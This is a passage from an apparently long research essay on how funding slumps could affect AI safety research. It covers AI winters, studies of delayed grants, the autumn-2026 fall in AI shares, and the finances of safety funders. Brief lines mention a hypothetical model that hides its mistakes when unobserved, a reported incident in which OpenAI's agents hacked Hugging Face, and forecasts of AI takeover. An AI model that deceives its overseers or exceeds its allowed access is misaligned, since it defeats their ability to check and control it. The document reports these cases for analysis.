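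Other companies bought or merged with roughly 136 of the 188 firms that exited, or 72 per cent. The share was 60 per cent of the 25 firms that exited before 2010, 83 per cent of the 35 in the 2010s, 77 per cent of the 31 from 2020 to 2022, and 70 per cent of the 97 since then. Some of the acquired or merged firms were successful at the time, so 72 per cent isn't a survival rate for failures.

Being absorbed could also leave little of a company intact. After the Lisp machine maker Symbolics went bankrupt, a financial company bought its assets in 1995 for about $535,000, and the shareholders got nothing. More recently, large companies have licensed a start-up's technology and hired its founders without buying the company itself. Google did this with Character.AI in 2024 for about $2.7 billion, and what remained of the company filed for bankruptcy two years later. The figures don't show how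 many researchers in the absorbed firms continued the same work.

### Was it the hardware?

Hooker's essay offers a rival explanation for the comeback. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In this account, neural networks lost out for decades until suitable hardware and software became available.

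A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another, so a computer could in principle do them all at once. Ordinary processors are designed to carry out complicated instructions more or less in sequence, and spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and films, do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel.

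Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Neural network researchers had known for years that they needed massively parallel computers, which the essays in Hinton and Anderson's book on associative memory had argued for in the early 1980s. But developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, which no unfashionable research group could afford. People who bought video games eventually paid for the development of suitable chips instead.

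Large datasets arrived at about the same time. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, which became the basis of an annual contest. In 2012 the contestants had about 1.2 million photographs for training and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet, which Hinton entered with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights and trained for less than a week on two GPUs. A network of that size trained on only a few thousand photographs would mostly have memorised them.

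The contest mattered partly because its results were hard to dispute. Reviewers could reject LeCun's 2012 paper because they disliked his approach, but the contest organisers scored every entry on the same photographs.

But GPUs and data alone didn't produce AlexNet. The other contestants had the same photographs and could have bought the same processors. AlexNet's makers also had a design descended from LeCun's convolutional network of 1989, a training method that Hinton had helped to develop, and years of practical experience with both. The lean years also produced useful software, such as LUSH, a programming language that LeCun and Bottou released in 2002 and that Hooker lists among the first good tools for neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons from history for researchers working on language models, recommends doing such early work deliberately. It accepts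 Hooker's point that hardware guides research, and urges researchers to develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available.

Somebody else might have reinvented the methods once GPUs were cheap. Hooker counts three separate inventions of backpropagation, in 1963, 1976 and 1988, though other historians give different dates. Ideas can also return after a complete break. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s, and the designers of modern machines rediscovered his main ideas a century later. Hooker finds no continuous path from his work to theirs.

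Rediscovery therefore seems likely, but it could have been slow. Hinton, LeCun and the others probably made deep learning arrive some years earlier and had less effect on whether it arrived at all. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware, and it is just as hard to guess how long the field would have taken without its most persistent members.

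### Studies with a comparison group

Economists have measured what happens to laboratories and researchers when grants stop, using comparison groups that the history of AI lacks. Most of this work covers American biomedical research, where the main grant, the R01 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), lasts four or five years before the laboratory must renew it. Sometimes the NIH renews a grant but the money arrives late, for example because Congress has not yet passed a budget.

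*Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) compared laboratories whose renewed money arrived more than 30 days late with laboratories whose money arrived on time. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in spending in the second group from the change in the first to remove whatever affected both. Among the laboratories whose money was late, those with a single R01 grant from the NIH spent 52 per cent less over 16 months and 96 per cent less in the worst month, and took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. Spending stayed stable in those with several R01s. The delays weren't random, and the NIH may have hurried the projects it liked best. The estimates for publications were also too imprecise to show whether research output fell.

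In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax and census records to track what happened to people in laboratories when funding was delayed. Those in single-grant laboratories became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, or about 11 in 100 people instead of about 8. The effect lasted at least five years, and about half of the additional people without American jobs had left the country. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were 6.1 points more likely to have no American job, while the delays had no detectable effect on the employment of faculty or of anyone in laboratories with several grants.

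All of these laboratories eventually got their money, and delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. So the losses came from a temporary problem at laboratories that the funder had already decided to keep. A permanent cut could well be worse. The results also give the best support so far for the value of a second funder. In the British case, the evidence for this rested on two men who left Edinburgh.

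*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examines what happens when a whole field loses money. It uses records from 22 universities for 2001 to 2017 to compare researchers in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily dropped by at least 40 per cent with others who never faced such a drop. The affected researchers published about 15 per cent less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited than average. Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80 per cent of the average rate.

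Company money replaced some of what the researchers lost. In fields that received any private funding, that funding rose by 29 per cent. Their chance of appearing on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be less important and were more likely to belong to companies. A safety group that turned to an AI company in a slump might keep its staff but lose some of its freedom to publish. Babina and colleagues also mention that in 2004, during neural networks' own lean period, DARPA's budget for university computer science fell from $214 million to $123 million. The government gave the growth of corporate funding as one reason.

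A widely reported estimate of the value of NIH grants has a weakness similar to the historian's in the invented example. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that he and three other economists used old peer-review scores to find the grants that a 40 per cent smaller budget would have eliminated between 1980 and 2007, then looked for links between these grants and new drugs. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had such a link, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. That is a good reason to worry about cuts, but it doesn't show what share of these grants led to anything, or which drugs would have appeared without them.

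### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's cuts to science since early 2025 have been far more severe than a late payment, but most of the evidence so far comes from surveys. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grant holders, in which 35 per cent had got all their money back after the first cuts and 27 per cent had got none.

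Young researchers say they are considering leaving. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine soon after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* (Shalev, Nowels and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,904 holders of early-career NIH awards, and 18 per cent said they were much less likely to continue in research than a year before. Both surveys measure intentions, and people often stay in jobs they have thought about leaving.

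One newer study, *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), does have a comparison group. It examines economists' choice of subject, using working papers from before and after news reports in early 2025 revealed that US federal agencies were checking grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". At universities that relied heavily on federal money, the share of papers using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other American universities. About half of this fall came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, so the economists weren't only rewording their abstracts.

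The fall was similar among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests that researchers were censoring themselves. Rohner and colleagues found no matching fall in the number of papers. The result is somewhat fragile, because the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when they classified authors by their own university alone, rather than by their co-authors' universities too. Still, it suggests that researchers can abandon a subject while their total output stays level. Anyone who tracked AI safety research by counting papers from the same people could miss such a change.

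### Why safety research is different

Neural network researchers could hope that their method would one day plainly beat its rivals, and in 2012 it did. Much of safety research can't expect such a clear success. Suppose a team finds before release that a model hides its mistakes when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is checking, and the developer fixes the problem. If no accident follows, the public record looks the same as if the model had been harmless all along, so a sceptical funder could reasonably ask what the money had bought.

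Some safety work does succeed in public. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that alignment researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much more useful. But its success in products left open whether it would control a far more capable system. A funder that waited for safety research to have a public success like that of neural networks on ImageNet might favour work with commercial uses and neglect the rest.

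The lack of a decisive test also makes bad work harder to spot. Lenat kept promising a breakthrough for decades, even though people could see that Cyc was not reading and learning as he had predicted. A safety programme meant to prevent a rare disaster could be on the wrong track for just as long, with fewer visible signs of failure. Patient funders would have to judge safety research by intermediate results, such as whether a method finds faults that other researchers have planted in a model.

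Timing also matters more for safety research than it did for neural networks. The delay hurt the inventors of convolutional networks considerably, but the networks were just as useful in 2012 as they would have been in 2002. A safety method that arrives after developers have deployed the systems it was meant for may be of very little use.

Suppose a problem needs five years' work by a full team, and developers will need the answer in eight years. A slump lasts for the first four years. If half the team stays, it completes two years' worth of work during the slump and the other three years' worth afterwards, and finishes in year seven. If everyone leaves, and hiring and training a new team takes three years after the slump, the work starts in year eight and finishes in year 12.

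The second team would count as a comeback, but it would finish four years too late. Real deadlines are unknown, and a slump might postpone them by slowing AI development. Even so, a safety funder has more reason to worry about how many trained people leave in the first year or two than about whether the field eventually recovers. The studies of late grants measure those early losses directly, at least in biomedicine.

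## What kind of downturn could hit AI safety research now?

At the end of 2026, AI safety research is more exposed to a market crash than to a repeat of the earlier winters. AI shares fell steeply in October and November and again in early December, while AI systems kept improving and more people worried about their dangers. A crash like this would leave safety groups with less money and just as much work. A technical stall would give them more time, but would also make their warnings look exaggerated. Safety research can also lose support while AI companies prosper, as seems to have happened in 2025.

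### Four kinds of downturn

The earlier winters combined technical disappointment with failing markets or funders' loss of confidence, but today these could happen separately. In a market crash, investors lose confidence in AI companies' profits while capabilities keep improving. In a technical stall, AI systems stop getting much better. In a political turn, voters and governments move against AI. There could also be a loss of interest in risk, in which AI does well but funders, officials and the press stop worrying about its dangers.

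The effects in this table are guesses.

| Downturn | Money | Recruits | Influence | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash | Falls at AI companies and among donors who hold their shares | Fewer posts, but more engineers looking for work | Could go either way | As high as before |
| Technical stall | Falls, perhaps for years | Fewer | Falls | Lower for future systems |
| Political turn | May rise for testing and governance | More for policy work | Rises for people independent of AI companies | Depends on whether new limits work |
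| Loss of interest in risk | Falls while other AI money grows | Other AI work attracts them | Falls | As high as before, or higher |

In a market crash, an AI company can run short of money even if it keeps all its customers. Suppose it earns $50 billion a year and spends $80 billion, and investors cover the difference. If they stop, it must cut spending by more than a third. A commenter on the 2025 blog post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* pointed out that AI companies can reduce training and research at short notice, while data centres cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves. Safety research is therefore easier to cut than data centres.

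A technical stall would do more damage to recruitment. The essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a bust in large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), many funders would move on and AI safety would put off the clever young people it now attracts. It recommends pointing to harm that AI already does, such as chatbots manipulating their users. Research on such harm would probably be easier to defend in a stall than research on systems that no longer seemed to be coming.

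A political turn against AI may already have begun in the United States. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. A government under that pressure might pay for more testing of AI systems. It might also treat safety researchers as part of the industry, since some critics already call warnings about AI a corporate plot to raise share prices or shut out competitors.

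Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These are good answers, but someone campaigning against a local data centre may never hear them.

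Interest in risk can fall during a boom. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that the international AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit. Both changes came while investors were pouring money into AI. Attention returned in September 2026 for a reason that had little to do with markets. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how dozens of politicians called for new safety rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI.

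### AI shares in the autumn of 2026

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached a record share price on 6 October 2026. By 20 November its shares had fallen 47.5 per cent, wiping out more than $2.5 trillion of market value. Over the same period, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 per cent and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6 per cent.

Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest ever, did not stop the fall. The shares were priced at $83 and began trading on 19 November. They reached $115.10 that day and closed the next day at $88.91, 23 per cent below that peak.

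Nvidia's share price alone is a poor measure of confidence in AI. Some of Nvidia's losses had causes specific to the company, including a scandal over its chief executive and a reported investigation of its accounting. Bomey also mentions tightening credit and declining confidence in AI spending. Investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, which tends to push down share prices generally.

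The recovery that followed was short. The Nasdaq had climbed to 24,800 by 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December it fell 2.4 per cent to 24,187, and the software company Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported. The deeper worry is whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the money going into chips and data centres, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

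The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the last quarter of 2026. The Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Nvidia, by contrast, had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Nvidia's sales are good evidence that companies are still building data centres, but not that the people who use them will pay enough to cover the cost.

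Many people had expected a fall. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes a Bank of England warning of a "sudden correction" and says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly compared the boom to the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a crash highly likely.

Many forecasters were wrong about why shares would fall. In December 2025, for example, *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that marketing had vastly overstated what current AI could do. A year later, shares were falling, but AI progress seemed to be speeding up.

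China had a similar crash first. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Baker (2026) reports that China's index of AI shares fell by 40 per cent even as Chinese models took a growing share of the world market. Officials are also preparing for trouble that could come even if the technology works. In November the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, said its staff were modelling three possible results of AI: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings*, 2026). Rising unemployment could easily turn voters against AI even while AI companies were making money.

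### How 2026 differs from 1973 and 1987

British AI had few customers in 1973, so a single research council could badly damage it by withdrawing funding. In 1987 AI companies had customers, but many soon left. Nvidia's sales doubled in the year its share price nearly halved. AI now has well over a billion users, working products and far more private money than government money, so it is hard to imagine one official report or one new agency director causing a winter.

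A useful product can still be a bad investment. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that the best freely available models are at most about a year behind the leading ones, so a competitor could buy processors, run one of these models cheaply and undercut the leading companies. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, adds that investors have made bets that can't all succeed. If the developers of general models keep most of the revenue, companies that build products on those models will suffer, and vice versa. Some AI shares should therefore crash even if AI as a whole does very well.

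Debt and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers, add to the danger. Baker expects the circular financing to unravel in a crash. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Some of Nvidia's growth may have come from such deals, which makes its doubled revenue less reassuring.

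Spending is also concentrated. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and three of them are not succeeding despite the expense. AI in the 1970s also depended on a few laboratories, but those in each country shared one main funder. Today the failure of one large company could put many safety researchers out of work at once, while those at other companies kept their jobs.

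The dot-com crash may be a better guide than either winter. Baker recalls that the Nasdaq lost almost 80 per cent of its value and the S&P 500 about half, yet people kept using the internet. More recently, Nvidia's shares fell by about 60 per cent in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year.

### Forecasts of a stall after 2030

The best-known argument for a coming stall is mainly about money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made it in a debate in about 2025. He estimated that the most expensive training run cost perhaps $5 million in 2020 and that the cost had since grown about 300 times, to roughly $1.5 billion. Another increase of that size would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which technology companies could not afford. If AI had not radically changed the economy by then, Kokotajlo expected "a bit of an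 AI winter", or at least slower progress.

*The case for AGI by 2030* similarly argues that spending on computers and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) By then, either AI will have begun to speed up its own development or progress will probably slow significantly. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, without a transformative commercial success, repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until about 2050. It also predicts that natural text for training will run out at about the same time as the money.

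Kokotajlo now expects AI to transform its own development before funding runs out. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his middle estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of that before 2029. The main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues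 want the whole industry to pause, and governments then to reach an international agreement.

This doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, because he expected the slowdown only if AI had not transformed the economy by about 2030. But if 2027 and 2028 pass without such systems, the argument about money will apply again, and investors may be less willing to pay for larger training runs than they were in 2025. Safety researchers who had endorsed the shorter forecasts would then face stalled AI progress, a shortage of money and some embarrassment at the same time.

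The forecasts have moved too much to build a budget on. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is. Forecasts had moved the other way in 2025, when the predicted date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2030 to 2033, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but also that many people are sceptical.

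### Would a crash help or harm safety research?

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued in 2024 that a crash would mostly do harm. Donors would have less to give because much of their wealth rises and falls with AI shares. People who had warned about AI might look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass. Cancelled projects would then hurt morale, which could lead to quarrels and more bad press.

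His worry about money applies to both a market crash and a technical stall, but his worry about credibility fits a stall much better. The fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026 didn't make AI look weak, and there is little sign so far that people have stopped listening to warnings about AI.

Todd's one consolation was that a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, so the danger would be further off when money was short. He thought a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might lengthen his own forecasts by a couple of years. Nvidia's shares have now fallen by nearly that much, but prominent forecasters have shortened their forecasts. Todd also accepted that shares could crash without investment falling much, and that only a large and lasting fall in spending on computers would slow AI a lot. Safety researchers could therefore lose money without getting more time to do their work, which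 is worse than the case he described.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* presents a crash as the best chance to restrict AI companies, because their executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a 2024 forum discussion, one participant suggested using a lull in lobbying to pass controls on large models and agree on international treaties. Another idea was to require companies to get approval before release, with independent auditors checking their safety tests.

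Commenters on the 2025 post doubted that a crash would weaken the industry so much. They argued that Google and other giants would survive and could buy failed companies' teams. One commenter expected outrage only from investors, who are used to losing bets. The post concedes that talk of powerful AI would fail to persuade people after a crash. It recommends funding a movement outside AI safety, and in the comments its author names artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and some Christians as people already angry about AI.

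Events in 2026 suggest that restrictions don't need a crash, since politicians called for safety rules in early September, about a month before AI shares peaked. A crash might still make rules easier to pass if it made winning the AI race less valuable. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. But a company close to bankruptcy also has reasons to rush out a product, and a government worried about recession may prefer to help the industry. Baker already saw a need to argue against bailouts in November.

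Others hope that a bust would give researchers more time. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* calls this the biggest benefit, reasoning that there would be no bubble if LLMs were a quick route to AGI. But it also accepts that AI could transform the economy without its makers profiting from it. In that case, share prices could collapse without giving researchers more time, which only a technical stall would reliably do.

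One commenter on the essay estimated that training the largest models of 2031 might take 200 to 400 times as much computation as in late 2025 if the bubble doesn't burst, and that a bust might reduce that by up to two thirds. With steady growth, a 300-fold increase over six years is about 2.6-fold a year, so a threefold reduction would be a delay of a little over a year. The delay would be longer if growth was already slowing, but most plans for safety research would need more than one extra year.

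*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts that a crash will not dry up funding for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. It also expresses the hope that a crash will make people reconsider whether AGI is close. That would be sensible if technical progress had stalled, but after a crash like that of autumn 2026, it would mean judging AI's abilities more by share prices than by what AI systems can do.

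Even if AI progress stalled, it would still be unclear how much to spend on safety. The post cites a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. One reply was that many of those experts could still see a chance of 10 per cent or more, which would be enough to justify the work. An objection to this was that it depends on what else the money could do, since a donor unsure about AI might fund work to reduce the risk of nuclear war instead.

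## Which of today's safety funders would still be paying?

Most of today's safety funders would probably keep paying something through a slump, but how much they give depends heavily on the value of AI shares. One couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies about half of the grants for AI safety outside the AI companies, and many of the donors who might rival them own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Governments rely less on the stock market, but they give less and increasingly want work on national security. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, smaller funders replaced only part of its money.

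### Who pays now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new people. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

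These are commitments, and some run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. A group with a three-year grant may have only a third of it to spend in the first year, so researchers will receive less than the full billion dollars in 2026.

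*AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough totals for the main funders, compiled in the summer of 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
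| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Unclear; it also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 total is its first-half figure doubled, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. With a few smaller funders included, Coefficient gave nearly three quarters of the total in 2025. In 2026 it would give about 56 per cent of roughly $1.8 billion, and the top three funders together would give about 90 per cent.

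The field is therefore becoming less dependent on one couple, but perhaps more dependent on AI wealth. Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from the couple. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Other donors supplied just over $200 million of that, and most of the rest came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI in 2026.

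Good Ventures could keep giving for a while. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $7.94 billion in assets and $377 million in spending for 2024. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. If Good Ventures paid all of that each year, its 2024 assets would last about four years without investment gains or new gifts. But the couple behind Good Ventures have more money elsewhere. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts their fortune at $20 billion.

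### Small funders can disappear in a boom

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026, when more money was available for AI safety than ever before. It had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Coefficient's public AI grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Many of the fund's recipients were independent researchers or founders with little more than an idea.

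The fund's managers wanted to do other work. In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing head adds that the grants he found most exciting often carried legal risks for the charity that hosted the fund. Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, will give out most of the remaining balance. The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which began with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

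Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too. Since 2023, Giving What We Can had relied on only these two funds to spend its donors' money on reducing catastrophic risks (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). Another intermediary, the Meridian Institute, failed in 2025. After it announced that it was winding down, the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations had set up with over $10 million, needed a new manager (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

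None of these closures took much money out of the field. But a researcher who needs $40,000 in a slump may find the remaining funders too busy rescuing organisations with budgets a hundred times that size.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. At the price of the company's November share offering, the pledge was worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). One per cent of that would roughly equal Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2026. If the shares fell to half the offering price, the pledge would be worth $56 billion.

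Nobody knows how much of it will go to safety. The founders might prefer to fund medicine, poverty relief or animal welfare, and at least one plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children. Pollard also quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic's employees may give sooner, since many already take part in a company scheme that matches their donations. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the match for early employees was three to one. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so they would have to hold them even if the price fell before then. The trustees of the System Development Foundation similarly watched their shares in a software company fall in the 1970s because they could not sell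 them.

Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may do little for independent safety research. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the company, and that the only specific example given of how the fund might be used is helping workers harmed by AI. The fund will be a limited-liability company, so unlike an American private foundation, it will not have to pay out at least 5 per cent of its assets each year. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, quote an accounting professor who calls the announcement an intention rather than "an act now".

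The OpenAI Foundation has gone further towards making grants. It has promised $1 billion for several causes, including medical research, and *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about a quarter will go to AI safety in 2026. Its main asset is a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, which Olson values at about $130 billion, though that figure looks out of date. A foundation that rich could pay $250 million a year through almost any slump if it could sell some shares. But OpenAI has put off its own share offering until 2027, and a poor market could delay it again.

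Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to charity of all kinds. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, which is only a guess, the field would gain about $1.9 billion a year and roughly double. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that if more of the money for outsiders who check on AI companies comes from AI shares, a fall in those shares will reduce it. Redwood, one of these outsiders, ran on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026.

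### How far grants would fall

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, $8 billion of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 per cent of the total each year, or $500 million. If the AI shares halve in value and nothing else changes, the donor has $6 billion and gives $300 million, a fall of 40 per cent. In general, the percentage fall in grants equals the fraction of wealth in AI shares multiplied by the percentage fall in their value, here 0.8 × 50 per cent.

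The donor could instead give 5 per cent of average wealth over the last three years. If wealth was $10 billion in each of the two years before the crash, the average is now $8.67 billion, and grants fall by only 13 per cent, to $433 million. If the shares never recover, the average keeps falling, and by the third year grants are 40 per cent lower than before the crash. Researchers would therefore have about two years to find other money or finish their work.

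Averaging protects grants even more after a rapid boom. Suppose the donor's wealth had grown from $2.5 billion to $5 billion and then $10 billion before the crash reduced it to $6 billion. The three-year average would rise from $5.83 billion to $7 billion, so grants would increase by 20 per cent in the year of the crash. But grants in the last boom year would have been only $292 million instead of $500 million. A donor who thinks the next two years matter most would find that hard to accept.

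No safety funder has published enough about its investments for anyone to do this calculation with real numbers. Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook, now Meta, which is spending heavily on AI, and he invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Cuts of this kind have happened before. When technology shares fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy reduced that year's planned giving to the charities GiveWell recommends from $500 million to $350 million.

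Suppose Coefficient cut its AI grants from $1 billion to $600 million. If Longview's donors and the OpenAI Foundation were in similar trouble, the next four funders in the table would have to replace the missing $400 million. Together they expect to give $170 million in 2026, so they would have to more than triple their spending.

### AI shares as a hedge

Some donors hold AI shares partly because they worry about AI. This strategy, called mission hedging, means owning investments that gain value when the problem a donor cares about becomes more urgent. The donor in the example would have $18 billion for safety work if AI advanced fast and AI shares doubled, and $6 billion if AI stalled and the shares halved, though the danger would then be further off.

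Selling AI shares can be expensive too. If AI transformed the economy, AI companies could come to make up most of the stock market, and a donor who had sold their shares would have relatively little to spend when the technology was most powerful. Keeping the shares has worked as a hedge so far. Fortune described Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic as worth $500 million, and by the time of the share offering it was worth billions.

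*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a short forum post, objects that AI shares might well collapse if advanced AI goes badly, which is when donors need money most. A war, a disaster or emergency regulation could ruin AI companies without making existing systems safe. The post also cites the technical evidence of progress to answer the argument that falling shares probably mean AI has turned out weaker than expected.

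In the autumn of 2026, AI shares were falling even as prominent forecasters expected powerful AI sooner, which supports the objection. One bad autumn doesn't outweigh several years of large gains, but it does show that AI shares are an unreliable way to fund researchers' salaries, which have to be paid every year.

Owning the shares also creates a conflict of interest. A donor who would lose billions if governments halted AI development might hesitate to fund people campaigning for a halt. Moskovitz has at least spoken against his financial interest by saying that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit personally. This reduces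 the conflict, but the nonprofit will still have less to give if the shares fall.

### When the FTX Future Fund collapsed

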